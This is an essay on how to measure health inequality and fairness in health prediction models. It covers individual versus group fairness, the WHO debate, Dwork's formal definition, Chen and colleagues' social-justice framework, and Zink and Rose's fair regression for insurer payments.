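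In their published response, Murray, Gakidou and Frenk said they had never rejected research on social inequality. They wanted a better description of health inequality, which researchers could then use income or education to explain. They also pointed out a weakness in group comparisons. Researchers who measure only the health gap between people with more and less education will miss any inequality unrelated to education.

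The two approaches gave very different results when applied to the same countries. In a critique also called *World Health Report 2000*, Braveman, Starfield and Geiger (2001) ranked 44 countries by WHO's measure and by two standard measures of the gap in child mortality between rich and poor. The rankings barely agreed, and further analysis showed a modest negative correlation. WHO's ranking was closer to a ranking by average child mortality, so it is unclear how much new information it provided. Braveman and colleagues added that a health minister whose country ranked badly would not know where to begin.

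Murray's commentary on this critique used data from the Central African Republic. Children in wealthier households there had a lower median risk of death, but the risk varied widely among households of similar wealth because of differences in sanitation, water supply, infant feeding and other factors. If a child lives in a community with a poor immunisation programme, it doesn't help her that her risk is unrelated to income or race. Murray also noted that economists measure income inequality across all individuals or households before asking how much of it class or race explains.

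Murray's example is a good reason to measure more than the gap between rich and poor, but a weaker reason for using the individual measure to rank governments. Asada and Hedemann imagine a country where health varies little overall, but where the state discriminates against a cultural group and nearly all the sickest people belong to it. In a second country, health varies more, though equally within each group. WHO's method would give the first country the better score. Asada and Hedemann also doubt that the measure was free of values. One could rank forests by how much the heights of their trees vary, but the ranking wouldn't show which forest was better. By including inequality in a performance score, WHO assumed that variation in health was bad, at least where someone could do something about it.

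According to *Scoping review of the World Health Organization's underlying equity discourses*, WHO's equity initiative of 1995 to 1998 aimed to reduce differences between groups, but its researchers emphasised individuals from 1998 to 2003. WHO has since gone back to groups in much of its work. Its *Health Inequality Monitor* now breaks health data down by characteristics such as age, economic status, education, place of residence and sex, and its country profiles cover 195 countries, areas and territories.

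### Why a gap between groups might matter

The philosopher Daniel Hausman believes that individuals are what ultimately matter, yet he opposes measuring health inequality between them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that egalitarians like him care about how well people's lives go overall, and health is only one part of that. If A is healthier than B, but B has more friends and has accomplished more, B may well be better off. B would then have no grounds to complain that the difference in their health is unjust. Hausman makes an exception for differences in health so large that nothing else could make up for them.

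Hausman argues that differences between well-studied social groups are better evidence. People with low incomes, for example, tend to be worse off in other respects too, so better friendships are unlikely to make up for their worse health. A gap between groups therefore matters because researchers can use it to draw inferences about individual lives.

Powers and Faden would reject the first part of this argument, because in their theory B's friendships can't make up for poor health. They could accept the part about evidence, since they also expect deprivations to accumulate in the same groups. But inferring which group is better off overall from differences in health sometimes fails. In 2019 life expectancy was 81.8 years for Hispanic Americans and 78.8 for non-Hispanic white Americans, and few people would conclude that Hispanic Americans were better off overall. Hausman's argument works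 best where other evidence already shows which group is disadvantaged.

Iris Marion Young gives a more direct reason to compare groups. She agrees that individuals are the basic unit of moral concern, but attributes the most troubling inequalities to social structures, meaning the relations between social positions that shape people's opportunities. These structures affect people as tenants, women or members of a racial minority. In town 2, one tenant who dies at 60 might have been unlucky, but the gap of 13.3 years between owners and tenants would be a reason to inspect the housing if it appeared in a real town with thousands of residents.

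Young recommends comparing people by categories that we already know affect how they relate to one another, such as class, race, gender and occupation. This is sensible, but researchers will then tend to find injustice where they expect it. They may miss a group nobody has thought to define, such as people who live downwind of a particular factory. A gap between groups also doesn't show what caused it. Tenants in town 2 might have moved there because they were already ill and could not afford to buy a home.

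Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen prefers to define health inequality across individuals, and objects that group measures overlook inequality within groups. In town 1, the gap between owners and tenants is zero, although one tenant can expect to live 20 years longer than another. Lippert-Rasmussen also considers the choice of groups arbitrary. Of the ten ways to divide town 1's six residents into two groups of three, four show no gap in average life span, four show a gap of 6.7 years and two show a gap of 13.3 years. The residents' health is the same in every case, so anyone who prefers one division has to explain why that division matters for justice.

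According to Young, the right groups to compare are those that reflect the major social causes of ill health. Lippert-Rasmussen replies that the morally relevant inequalities may not fall between those groups. Like the luck egalitarians, he also counts genetic bad luck as an injustice, but a condition that is equally common in every social group produces no difference between groups to measure.

These objections are serious if injustice consists in a gap between groups, but weaker if the gap is only used as evidence of injustice. Nir Eyal defends this more modest use, though he rejects many of the arguments for group measures. He calls inequalities between advantaged and disadvantaged groups "rough indicators" of other wrongs, such as racial discrimination. These inequalities can also be a proxy for the bad luck that luck egalitarians consider unjust, because people in a disadvantaged group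 often face circumstances that make them less responsible for their poor health.

Measures of group inequality and individual inequality can both mislead. Deaths of despair among white Americans narrowed a racial gap without correcting any wrong done to Black Americans. In Asada and Hedemann's first country, an official who looked only at individuals would see nothing wrong.

Much of the dispute is easier to settle if we separate the moral question of whose inequality matters from the practical question of what to measure. Yukiko Asada discusses the practical question at what she calls the policy level. Individual measures are easier to compare between countries, which often define class or ethnicity differently, and they don't require combining separate results for income, education and race into one figure. Group measures often make it clearer what to do. An official who learns that infant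 deaths are concentrated among families with little schooling knows where to start, whereas individual measures are "one step removed from policy". Asada has also proposed a method that tries to combine the advantages of both.

One can therefore believe that only individuals matter morally and still collect data on groups. This is probably the most defensible position for a hospital that uses a prediction model, because the people who run the model can change its training data or threshold, and they need to know which patients are poorly served by the current choices.

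### Individual fairness in machine learning

Computer scientists have had a similar debate, though mostly about decisions rather than health itself. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, gave individual fairness its standard mathematical form:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here x and y are two people, and M(x) is the set of probabilities with which a system gives x each possible outcome. The left side is the difference between the two people's sets of probabilities. The right side is the distance between the two people, from 0 if they are alike for the purpose at hand to 1 if they are as different as possible. With only two outcomes, such as an advanced operation and a conservative one, the left side can be the difference between their chances of getting the advanced operation. If two patients are 0.05 apart and one has a 90% chance of getting the advanced operation,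 the other's chance must be between 85% and 95%.

A threshold breaks this rule. Suppose surgeons follow the 10% threshold for ADNEX, the model for ovarian tumours. A woman with a score of 9.9% is certain to get the conservative operation, and a woman with a score of 10.1% the advanced one. Their chances of getting the advanced operation differ by 100 percentage points, however alike the two women are. Dwork and colleagues allow the system to decide partly at random, so that a person's chances can change gradually. This suits online advertising, one of their main examples, better than surgery. In medicine it may be more reasonable to apply the rule to the risk scores and accept that any threshold will separate some similar patients.

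This approach depends on who decides that two people are similar. Dwork and colleagues expect a regulator to impose the similarity measure, or a civil rights organisation to propose one, rather than trusting the company that uses the system to choose it. They want the measure to be public and open to revision, and they admit that obtaining it is one of the most challenging parts of their approach. Their closest medical example, AALIM, did not supply the measure that the theory needs. That project searched for similar heart patients using echo videos, heart sounds, electrocardiograms and doctors' reports, so that a physician could see what other doctors had concluded about those patients.

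Dwork and colleagues developed the idea because they found statistical parity, a common form of group fairness, inadequate. Statistical parity requires a system to give each outcome at the same rate in every group. A firm could satisfy it by interviewing equal shares of minority and other applicants, but deliberately pick the least qualified minority applicants and later cite their failure as a reason not to hire from that minority. A hospital could likewise offer a care programme to equal shares of Black and white patients while choosing the Black patients who needed it least.

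Individual fairness does not guarantee equal rates between groups, however. Dwork and colleagues proved that, with two outcomes, the largest difference in rates it permits equals the Earthmover distance between the groups. For two groups of equal size, this is the smallest average distance within pairs that can be achieved by pairing each member of one group with a member of the other.

In the example of the two towns, suppose a regulator sets the distance between two people at 0.01 for every year of difference in their expected life spans, and a clinic has to decide who gets a new treatment. In town 1, every owner has an exact counterpart among the tenants, so the clinic must treat both groups at the same rate. In town 2, even the best pairing of owners with tenants leaves an average distance of 0.133, so the rates may differ by up to 13.3 percentage points. The clinic may treat tenants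 at a higher rate because they are sicker, or owners at a higher rate because they are expected to live longer. Individual fairness permits either policy, so the reason for choosing between them has to come from a theory of justice.

### Whether individual and group fairness conflict

Many researchers treat individual and group fairness as conflicting. If a college admits more applicants from a disadvantaged group to equalise admission rates, a rejected applicant can point to someone with the same test score who got in. Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that the real disagreement is about why the groups' scores differ.

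Suppose the college believes that disadvantage lowers the scores of applicants from one group by an average of 100 points. It can require equal admission rates, which is a group measure, or it can use an individual measure that adjusts for the disadvantage, so that an applicant from that group with 1,500 points counts as similar to someone from the other group with 1,600. Either way, an applicant with a higher raw score may lose a place to someone with a lower one. If the college instead believes that the difference comes from personal choices, it can compare the raw scores, or require only that its predictions be equally well calibrated in both groups. Binns sets out the options as follows.

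| Assumed source of the difference | Individual measure | Group measure |
|---|---|---|
| Personal choices | Compare people on their raw features | Equal calibration |
| Unjust structures | Adjust the features for disadvantage, then compare | Equal rates of each outcome |

The measures in each row reflect much the same view of the facts, and the conflict is between the rows. Suppose a hospital offers rehabilitation only to patients who keep their appointments, and patients from one district miss theirs because no bus runs there. The hospital can disregard some of their absences or aim for equal referral rates across districts. A patient from another district who objects to either policy is disputing whether the lack of a bus should count.

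This is a convincing account of where the disagreement lies, but it doesn't make it easier to resolve. Health also fits the table less neatly than college admissions do. Ovarian tumours are more often malignant after menopause, and this difference is due to neither choice nor injustice. Binns allows for other morally harmless causes, so this case belongs in the first row, and it would be absurd to insist on equal rates of surgery before and after menopause. But biology, poverty and discrimination all contribute to many diseases, and nobody knows in what proportions, so a hospital can defend a measure from either row.

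Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, makes four criticisms of individual fairness as a definition of fairness. The simplest is that treating similar people similarly isn't enough. A system that recommends rejecting every college applicant does this, because it treats everyone the same, yet capable applicants can rightly complain. A triage system that sent every patient home would also meet the definition.

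The other criticisms concern the similarity measure. If developers train a system to imitate human judgments of similarity, it may also learn the judges' implicit biases. If people choose the measure themselves, they have to make moral judgments first, so individual fairness can't be the source of those judgments. For many tasks, the relevant values may also have no common scale. If one patient is in severe pain and another is losing the ability to live independently, it is hard to say how similar their needs are, let alone express that similarity as a number between 0 and 1.

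Fleisher concludes that individual fairness is one tool among several for reducing bias. That seems right, though the point about prior moral judgments applies equally to group fairness, because someone has to decide which groups to compare and which rate to equalise. Dwork and colleagues acknowledged that individual fairness depends on such judgments when they left the similarity measure to regulators and the public.

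### Groups within groups

A group measure can also hide unfairness to smaller groups. Suppose a model looks for a disease in four groups, each with 100 people who have it.

| | Women | Men | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black patients | 70 found | 90 found | 160 of 200 (80%) |
| White patients | 90 found | 70 found | 160 of 200 (80%) |
| All patients | 160 of 200 (80%) | 160 of 200 (80%) | 320 of 400 (80%) |

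An audit can find that a model is equally sensitive for women and men, and for Black and white patients, even though it misses 30% of cases among Black women and only 10% among Black men. Computer scientists call this fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour a party. The model also misses 30% of cases among white men, but Powers and Faden would probably consider the failure more urgent for Black women because it is more likely to compound other disadvantages they face.

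Binns notes that checking every combination of characteristics becomes impractical as the combinations multiply, and that a model adjusted to satisfy all of them may fit chance patterns in the data. Ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,024 combinations. The ADNEX study included 434 women with cancer, so most of those groups would contain no cancers with which to measure the model's sensitivity. Four such characteristics would give 16 groups with an average of 27 cancers each. In a group of that size, one extra missed cancer would lower sensitivity by almost four percentage points, so an auditor couldn't tell a real difference from chance.

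Gakidou and colleagues at WHO could not observe individual risk, so they proposed approximating it by dividing populations into ever finer groups. One analysis that divided people in US counties by age, sex and race found a 41.3-year range in life expectancy, almost as wide as the range among all the world's countries. Measuring inequality between individuals, like measuring it between groups, therefore requires groups small enough for their members to be alike and large enough to yield reliable figures. Auditors of health models usually have to compromise between the two, and they have good reason to start with combinations of characteristics where they already suspect disadvantage.

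### Respect for particular people

However small the groups become, a model's prediction for a patient still depends on what happened to other people with similar records. Binns contrasts this with individual justice (*Einzelfallgerechtigkeit* in German law), the idea that a decision-maker should assess each case on its own merits. Individual fairness doesn't provide individual justice, despite the similar name. It is a form of group fairness with very small groups, in the sense that two people with the same recorded features always get the same prediction, whatever else is true of them.

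The philosophers Benedetta Giovanola and Simona Tiribelli argue in *Beyond Bias and Discrimination* (2022) that the debate on fair health algorithms has mostly equated fairness with non-discrimination, and non-discrimination with the absence of bias. They think fairness also concerns how goods are distributed and how people relate to one another. It requires equal respect for everyone as a person, and respect for each person as a particular individual.

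Two women might have the same ADNEX score, but one hopes to have children and would accept a higher risk of leaving a cancer partly untreated. Giving both the same operation would satisfy individual fairness and might satisfy every group measure. But a surgeon who didn't ask about their plans would fail to respect them as particular people. Powers and Faden would also object, on grounds of respect and self-determination.

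It is hard to see how a developer could build this kind of respect into a model, which can use only the information it receives. The requirement makes more sense for the clinic, where staff can explain a score, listen to what the patient wants and override the model's recommendation. But if doctors do so more readily for patients who are confident or well educated, they may bring back the inequalities that the developers tried to remove. Clinics that allow overrides should therefore record them and compare them between groups.

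### What one patient can learn from a group measure

At the 10% threshold, ADNEX missed 20 of the 434 cancers. Suppose the women had come from two social groups of equal size, with 217 cancers in each, and the model had missed 18 in one group and 2 in the other. Its sensitivity would be 92% in the first group and 99% in the second. Suppose also that the 296 women with benign tumours and low scores were split evenly between the groups.

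Of the 166 women in the first group with low scores, 18 have cancer, or nearly 11%. In the other group, 2 of 150 do, or about 1%. A low score is supposed to mean a risk below 10%, so it is much less reassuring for a woman in the first group. She has good reason to ask for further tests before her operation, and the hospital has good reason to reconsider the threshold for her group.

She can learn less from the figures if she later discovers that the model missed her cancer. If the model had worked as well for her group as for the other, it would have missed about 2 cancers in her group instead of 18. The difference between the groups therefore harmed roughly 16 of the 18 women, but nobody can tell from the rates whether she was one of them or whether her tumour was one that the model would have missed in anyone.

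To complain about her own case, she would do better to find a similar patient whom the model treated differently. In *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?*, Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues argue that measures of individual fairness should rely on such comparisons, and that finite evidence should be enough to show any violation. With some systems, an investigator can create the comparison by changing one word in the patient's description, as researchers do with language models. Otherwise the woman needs access to other patients' records, which hospitals rarely give, and an agreed standard for which patients count as similar.

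Equal rates would not have resolved her complaint either. If the model had missed ten cancers in each group, an auditor would have found no gap in sensitivity, but a doctor might still have overlooked a clear sign of cancer on her scan because the model gave it a low score.

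## Chen and colleagues' proposal to apply social justice to the whole development of a health model

Chen and colleagues propose social justice as the framework for ethical machine learning in health. They ask developers to examine the decisions made at every stage of a model's development, from the first research grant to the audits after a hospital starts using it. These include which disease to study, whose records to collect and what to count as the outcome. Most of the decisions that affect a model's error rates are made years before an auditor can compare those rates between groups.

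Chen and colleagues take the principle of justice from bioethics and the focus on social justice from public health ethics, citing Powers and Faden's 2006 book for the latter. They concentrate on differences between groups that arise from, or are related to, how people develop models. They leave out consent and privacy, which other reviews cover.

Chen and colleagues apply beneficence and non-maleficence mainly to groups of patients, which changes what the two principles require. A surgeon can't defend harming one woman by pointing out that the operation helps most women like her. A developer who asks whether a model benefits Black mothers as a group can make a similar defense, because any model will help some of them and fail others. Applying the principles to groups suits developers, who never meet the patients and decide for thousands of them at once. But a woman whom the model fails has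 to rely on her doctor, who still owes her beneficence as an individual.

### Five stages and one running case

Chen and colleagues divide development into problem selection, data collection, outcome definition, algorithm development and what happens after deployment. Their recurring example is Black mothers in the United States, who they say die in childbirth at three times the rate of white women. That figure comes from a study of deaths between 1987 and 1990, three decades before they used it. They call the difference unjust because it is connected to a history of doctors experimenting on enslaved women and forcibly sterilising Black women. This history is a good reason to suspect injustice in the present, but it doesn't show how much of today's gap a hospital could close.

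Injustice can begin before anyone builds a model, when a health problem attracts too little research. Maternal mortality is one example, and Chen and colleagues give a clearer one by comparing two genetic disorders of similar severity, sickle cell disease, which is more common in Black patients, and cystic fibrosis, which is more common in white patients. According to a 2018 analysis they cite, the National Institutes of Health, the largest funder of clinical research in the United States, spent 3.4 times as much per affected person on cystic fibrosis as on sickle cell disease, and private funders spent hundreds of times as much. The gap persisted even though Congress had recognised the neglect of sickle cell disease in a 1972 law.

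The ratio alone doesn't establish its cause. Private funding may depend more on the wealth and connections of patients' families than on anyone's view about race, although Powers and Faden would count that as one advantage leading to another. Either way, no measure of group fairness will detect the problem, because an auditor can't compute the error rate of a model that was never built because it lacked funding.

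At the next stage, problems arise from whose records exist and how good they are. Three quarters of Black women give birth at hospitals that serve predominantly Black patients, and these hospitals have higher rates of maternal complications. A team that trains its model on records from other hospitals will have data on few of these births. The US Centers for Disease Control also suppresses the figures for any county with fewer than ten deaths from a given disease, to protect privacy. Because maternal deaths are rare, this rule makes it harder to find out which places and hospitals are failing mothers.

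Chen and colleagues separate data losses that depend on the type of data from those that depend on the population. Clinical trials have the first kind, since an estimated 94% of adults with asthma would not have qualified for the trials that doctors used to define asthma treatment. The second kind occurred in California, where autism diagnoses among Hispanic children fell after federal policies required hospitals to verify citizenship. A model trained on those records would predict lower rates of autism among Hispanic children.

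Collecting more data of the same kind may not help. One team predicted acute kidney injury with a dataset of 703,782 adults, but women made up only 6.38% of the training data, and the model performed worse for them. Other researchers found that first training a model on a more balanced dataset does not simply solve the problem.

Faults are easiest to miss in the definition of the outcome. A general definition of maternal complications may overlook conditions such as fibroids, which are more common in Black women. Women can have different symptoms of acute coronary syndrome from men, and so they receive care later. A developer who takes diagnoses from clinical notes will therefore count some women with heart disease as healthy. If an auditor then tests the model against the same notes, it will look accurate for the women whose disease it misses. Developers who use the cost of care as a proxy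 for need run a similar risk.

During algorithm development, a model can learn a pattern that exists in the data but is dangerous to rely on in care. Hospitals treated pneumonia patients with asthma so aggressively that they survived more often than other pneumonia patients, and models trained on the results predicted that asthma lowered the risk of death. A doctor who trusted such a prediction might withhold the treatment that had saved earlier patients. In maternity care, a score for the chance of a successful vaginal birth after a caesarean gave Black and Hispanic women lower chances because of their race, although researchers did not understand what caused the correlation. The seemingly technical choice between minimising the average error and minimising the error in the worst-served group is also a judgment about how much errors affecting different groups matter.

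The running example is weakest at this stage. Chen and colleagues say that Black mothers in Brooklyn's wealthiest neighbourhoods have worse outcomes than white, Hispanic and Asian mothers in its poorest ones. If true, this would be strong evidence that income doesn't explain the gap. But the study they cite for it is about racial bias in how people assess pain, so the claim needs a better source.

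A hospital that adopts a biased model can make a fault in the data part of routine care. Chen and colleagues want regular audits that check each group for specific harms. They also warn that performance can change after deployment, citing a hospital whose models deteriorated significantly when it replaced its electronic record system. Their most encouraging example, which involves no machine learning, comes from California. The state reduced disparities in severe bleeding after childbirth by having staff weigh the sponges that had soaked up the blood, which made access to treatment more consistent. Chen and colleagues hope that models could recommend equally consistent rules. The example also supports their recommendation that researchers first ask whether a problem needs a model.

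Following one group of patients through all five stages shows why correcting a problem at a late stage often fails. If clinicians never recorded a woman's heart disease, adjusting the model's threshold won't reveal it. The framework doesn't offer a way to set priorities. A team that can afford either to collect records from hospitals that serve Black mothers or to audit its model every year will find good reasons for both, but no guidance on which to do first.

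### Paying insurers for patients with mental illness

Sherri Rose, one of Chen's co-authors, had already worked out one part of the fourth stage in detail. In *Fair Regression for Health Care Spending* (2019), Zink and Rose studied how US regulators pay health insurers. Insurers with sicker customers have higher costs, so regulators use a formula to predict each person's spending from age, sex and diagnosis codes, and adjust the insurer's payment to match. Risk adjustment, as this is called, applies in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative within the public programme for older people, and in the individual insurance markets created by the Affordable Care Act.

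If the formula predicts too little spending for a group, insurers lose money on its members. There is evidence that insurers respond by changing the drugs, services and doctors they cover so that these people will choose another plan. Zink and Rose therefore call a formula unfair if it underpredicts spending for a group specified in advance and so gives insurers a reason to avoid that group. The group they chose was people with mental health and substance use disorders, about 20% of the US population.

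The usual method, ordinary least squares, chooses the formula with the smallest total squared error. Zink and Rose add a penalty for the group's average shortfall, so that the computer minimises

Σₖ (Yₖ − Ŷₖ)² + λ · (1/n) Σᵢ (Yᵢ − Ŷᵢ)

Here Yₖ is the actual cost of person k's care and Ŷₖ is the cost the formula predicts. The first sum covers everyone, and the second covers only the n members of the group. The number λ sets how much weight a shortfall in the group gets relative to overall accuracy.

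Suppose there are ten people. Six have no mental illness and cost $5,000 each. Four have a mental illness, but only two of them have a diagnosis code that the formula can use. Those two cost $13,000 each, and the other two cost $9,000 each. The formula can set one payment for people with the code and another for people without it. The results, in thousands of dollars, are as follows.

| λ | Payment without the code | Payment with the code | Average shortfall in the group | Total squared error |
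|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $6,000 | $13,000 | $1,500 | 24 |
| 16 | $6,500 | $15,000 | $250 | 34 |
| 32 | $7,000 | $17,000 | −$1,000 | 64 |

Without a penalty, the insurer breaks even on the two people with the code and loses $3,000 on each of the other two, so the average shortfall is $1,500. It falls to $250 at λ = 16, and at λ = 32 the insurer makes money on the group. This can happen because the penalty is not squared, so it turns negative once the group is overpaid. It then rewards further overpayment until the squared error outweighs the reward.

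Zink and Rose tested the method on 100,000 people with private insurance, using their diagnoses in 2015 to predict their spending in 2016. Average spending was $11,520 for people with mental health and substance use disorders and $5,880 for everyone else. The table compares ordinary least squares, the penalty method, and an older method that requires the shortfall to be zero in the training data. R² is the share of the variation in spending that the formula explains.

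| Method | R² | Average shortfall in the group | Average overpayment for everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 12.9% | $1,872 | $293 |
| Penalty on the shortfall | 12.5% | $232 | $34 |
| Shortfall constrained to zero | 12.4% | $46 | $4 |

The constraint removed 98% of the shortfall and lowered R² by only half a percentage point. A second constrained method, which Zink and Rose developed themselves, did equally well. But the constrained methods often did poorly in simulations where the regression had the wrong form, while the penalty did better. The penalty has to be the right size, though, because tripling λ from its best value cut R² to 9% and left the group heavily overpaid. Regulators who judged formulas mainly by R² would have seen almost no difference between a formula that underpaid by $1,872 and one that underpaid by $46.

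The small example also shows a limit of correcting an average. At λ = 16, most of the improvement comes from paying the insurer $2,000 too much for each person with the code, while it still loses $2,500 on each person without it. Something similar may have happened in the study. The formula's categories identified a mental health or substance use disorder in 2.6% of people, although 13.8% had a diagnosis, and the largest relative change under the constraint was a 180% rise in the amount added for schizophrenia. Even if the formula were fair to the group on average, an insurer that could tell the two kinds of patient apart would still want to avoid those without a code, who can be most of the group.

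Someone also has to name a group before the payment formula can protect it, and the data don't record poverty or housing. Zink and Rose worry that relying on named groups favours large ones with well-funded advocates. *Identifying Undercompensated Groups Defined By Multiple Attributes in Risk Adjustment* (2021) offers a partial remedy, a method that searches the data for underpaid groups defined by several attributes at once. Correcting the payments for one group could also worsen them for others, but the early evidence is reassuring. Chen and colleagues report that later work, which included several groups in the formula, reduced the shortfall for most of the groups it left out.

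Fair payments to insurers don't guarantee fair care for patients. Zink and Rose measured predicted payments, not whether insurers would offer better coverage in return. The formula is also fitted to patients' past costs. If people with mental illness cost little because they couldn't find a psychiatrist, a perfectly accurate formula would pay insurers to maintain that lack of access.

### How much of Powers and Faden's theory survives

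Chen and colleagues cite Powers and Faden once and never use the six elements of well-being. They do keep the focus on groups that have historically been treated badly and the idea that disadvantages accumulate. Black mothers, for example, face a new obstacle at each stage, and the obstacles make one another worse.

Chen and colleagues don't keep the standard of sufficiency, and without it the framework gives no way to tell when a difference in performance is serious enough to act on. They mostly describe gaps between groups, which brings back the problem of levelling down, since the ratio of Black to white maternal deaths would improve if more white mothers died.

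The other elements of well-being appear only in passing. For example, Chen and colleagues mention that clinicians often treat Black patients with sickle cell disease as drug abusers when they seek care. They present this as part of the background to unequal funding, but for Powers and Faden it would be a failure of equal respect and an injustice in its own right. A developer considering all six elements might then ask whether a model trained on those clinicians' notes would reproduce this disrespect.

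At the end of the paper, Chen and colleagues come closer to Powers and Faden's later work, which made unequal power central to structural injustice. They ask how machine learning could shift power from established institutions, large corporations and already privileged patients to those with the greatest need. They suggest choosing problems that matter to underserved patients and evaluating how models affect patient autonomy. Developers and funders would still make these choices, so the suggestions would change how people use power more than who has it.

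The philosopher Rossmaier has since applied the theory much more fully to a different technology, commercial health apps. In *Commercial mHealth Apps and Unjust Value Trade-offs* (2022), he adopts all six elements and the sufficiency threshold, but analyses only two of the elements, self-determination and personal attachment. He argues that people who monitor their health with these apps often give up some of one or the other in return for better health, and that the sacrifice is greater for people who are already badly off.

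In one of his two invented cases, John, a 48-year-old with type 2 diabetes who lives alone, starts using an app to calculate his insulin doses and send his readings to his doctor. The app is convenient, but it replaces appointments that were among his few chances to talk to anyone. In the other, Jenny, a 17-year-old unhappy with her body after years of seeing idealised pictures on social media, buys a fitness bracelet. Its reminders make her feel guilty, and she begins to punish herself by eating less. Someone with close friends or a secure view of their own body could use the same products with little harm.

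Comparing error rates would not reveal John's loss, because the app could calculate every dose correctly for every social group and still leave him lonelier. Rossmaier's cases illustrate what the six elements can add, but they don't show how often such losses occur. They also expose a difficulty in Powers and Faden's theory, which doesn't allow an improvement in John's diabetes to cancel out his deeper isolation, but has no general rule for deciding whether he should keep the app. Rossmaier accepts that the trade may be just if better health makes a person more independent in other ways. In John's case, the sensible remedy is probably for the clinic to keep some of his appointments, but that is a staffing decision that app developers can't make.

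### Other frameworks with the same aim

Other researchers besides Chen and colleagues also turned to justice. In *Four equity considerations for the use of artificial intelligence in public health*, Smith, Axler and colleagues (2020) say that public health agencies should avoid creating or worsening health inequities and should also reduce them. Reducing them is more demanding, because a model that is equally accurate for everyone might avoid creating or worsening inequities while leaving every existing one in place.

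Smith and colleagues' four considerations are unequal access to the technology, bias and value judgments in the technology, differences in values between health systems, and fair decision-making procedures. Chen and colleagues say little about the last two. If one province trains its models to maximise total health and its neighbour gives priority to the worst off, similar patients in the two provinces will get different care. Smith and colleagues ask whether that would be inequitable, and leave the question open. Because they doubt that a diverse society will agree on what equity requires, they recommend transparent procedures that include the people least likely to benefit. *A proposed framework on integrating health equity and racial justice* (2021) focuses more narrowly on building racial equity and social justice into the development process.

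JustEFAB (2023), a guideline by Melissa McCradden and colleagues, concentrates on clinical use. Its name stands for justice, equity, fairness and anti-bias. It combines medical ethics with theories of justice and treats conflicts between values as design choices that a team has to make openly. It also recommends a silent trial, in which the model runs on current patients but clinicians don't see its predictions. A hospital can then discover that the model performs badly for some group before anyone acts on those predictions. The trial gives hospitals a definite point at which to refuse a model, which Chen and colleagues' five stages do not.

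### Whether anyone may impose an egalitarian standard

All these frameworks depend on the assumption that the people proposing them may tell others what justice requires of a model. Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2025), in *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias*, reject this assumption for many of the most important settings. People who call an algorithm biased in a guideline, a regulation or a protest are demanding that someone fix it or stop using it. Muralidharan and colleagues hold that people who exercise power, or try to, may make such a demand only if nobody could reasonably disagree with it. Otherwise they are imposing their own will, much as if they demanded that others keep the Sabbath.

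Disagreement counts as reasonable only if both sides reason flawlessly, have equally good evidence and are adequately motivated by morality. Muralidharan and colleagues think that people can reasonably disagree with the usual accounts of algorithmic bias even by this strict standard, because those accounts assume that inequality is bad in itself and that anyone who contributes to an unjust structure does wrong.

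Their main example is an algorithm for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can blind people with diabetes. Trained graders detect 90% of serious cases in every group. The algorithm detects 97% in an ethnic group M and 100% in everyone else. Among 1,000 patients in M with serious disease, it finds 70 more than the graders would. Patients in M therefore benefit, but the algorithm also creates a gap between groups where there was none. A strict egalitarian would forbid the algorithm, and a moderate one would see at least one thing wrong with it. Someone who believes in sufficiency may see nothing wrong, since 97% is plausibly enough.

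The verdict would change if the algorithm detected only 89% of cases in M, because those patients would then receive less than the existing standard of care. Muralidharan and colleagues argue that this is wrong under every reasonable theory. Even a libertarian would object, because patients legitimately expect the standard of care and a doctor who delivers less is deceiving them.

They then add that members of M attend screening less often because discrimination has pushed them into precarious work, and they can't afford the time off. Members of M make up at least 20% of people with diabetes but only 7.3% of referrals to specialists. The algorithm lowers their share of referrals to 7.1%, which makes an unjust disparity slightly worse. But one can reasonably hold that a clinic isn't responsible for discrimination at work and does no wrong by using a tool that helps all its patients. Muralidharan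 and colleagues would therefore call an algorithm biased only if it is less accurate for a group, the result is unjust by the most permissive reasonable standard, and its users have clearly failed in their responsibilities.

This is a serious problem for anyone who treats every gap as a wrong, but less so for Powers and Faden, who would condemn a difference between 97% and 100% only if it led to further disadvantage. It also doesn't prevent a hospital from following Chen and colleagues' recommendations voluntarily. Muralidharan and colleagues accept that a chief executive who decides her own company's algorithm is too biased to release imposes nothing on anyone. The objection applies mainly to regulators, and Chen and colleagues do want regulators to require equity audits.

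The best reply is that a hospital also exercises power. Patients in M have no say in the choice of algorithm and may have no other clinic to go to. If critics must satisfy every reasonable person before they may object, but the hospital need not do so before it acts, the existing distribution stays in place by default. Muralidharan and colleagues can answer that these patients are better off than they were with the graders. That is true, but other comparisons may matter too. If the developer could have reached 99% in both groups for the same money, the patients in M could reasonably ask why it didn't.

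The standard of care also changes. Once most patients get an algorithm that finds every serious case, doctors may expect that level of detection, and a 97% detection rate could then fall below the floor that Muralidharan and colleagues accept. Reasonable people will disagree about where the floor should be, so the fair procedures that Smith and colleagues recommend are useful here. A health authority that sets its standard publicly, with members of M taking part, has a better claim to impose it than one that simply announces what justice requires. An authority that prefers the permissive standard needs the same kind of justification.

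### What happens in practice

Few people who build models for public health seem to have adopted any of this. In *Machine Learning Applications in Population and Public Health* (2025), Pinto, Birdi and colleagues describe reviews they did before writing guidelines for the field. In the first, on noncommunicable diseases, they found that researchers rarely tried to reduce bias, and those who did mostly addressed bias related to sex. In the second, on risk factors for those diseases, nine of 20 studies mentioned algorithmic bias, usually superficially.

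The guidelines resemble Chen and colleagues' framework, unsurprisingly, since Marzyeh Ghassemi worked on both and McCradden was also on the team. The first of five recommendations is to work with communities that social and economic policies have disadvantaged, including on the choice of outcomes and inputs. Pinto and colleagues are franker than most about the drawbacks, warning that heavy documentation could delay help during an outbreak. They suggest that poorer countries begin by checking for bias in the highest-risk uses.

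*From Awareness to Action* (Altamirano, Portegies and Ghebreab, 2026) reports a survey, conducted between February and August 2025, of 73 researchers in the Netherlands who work on machine learning and public health. About 79% reported little to moderate familiarity with algorithmic fairness, and about 70% had minimal or no training in it. Most knew that fairness frameworks existed but could give no concrete details. Formal fairness checks were rare, as were attempts to correct or monitor problems.

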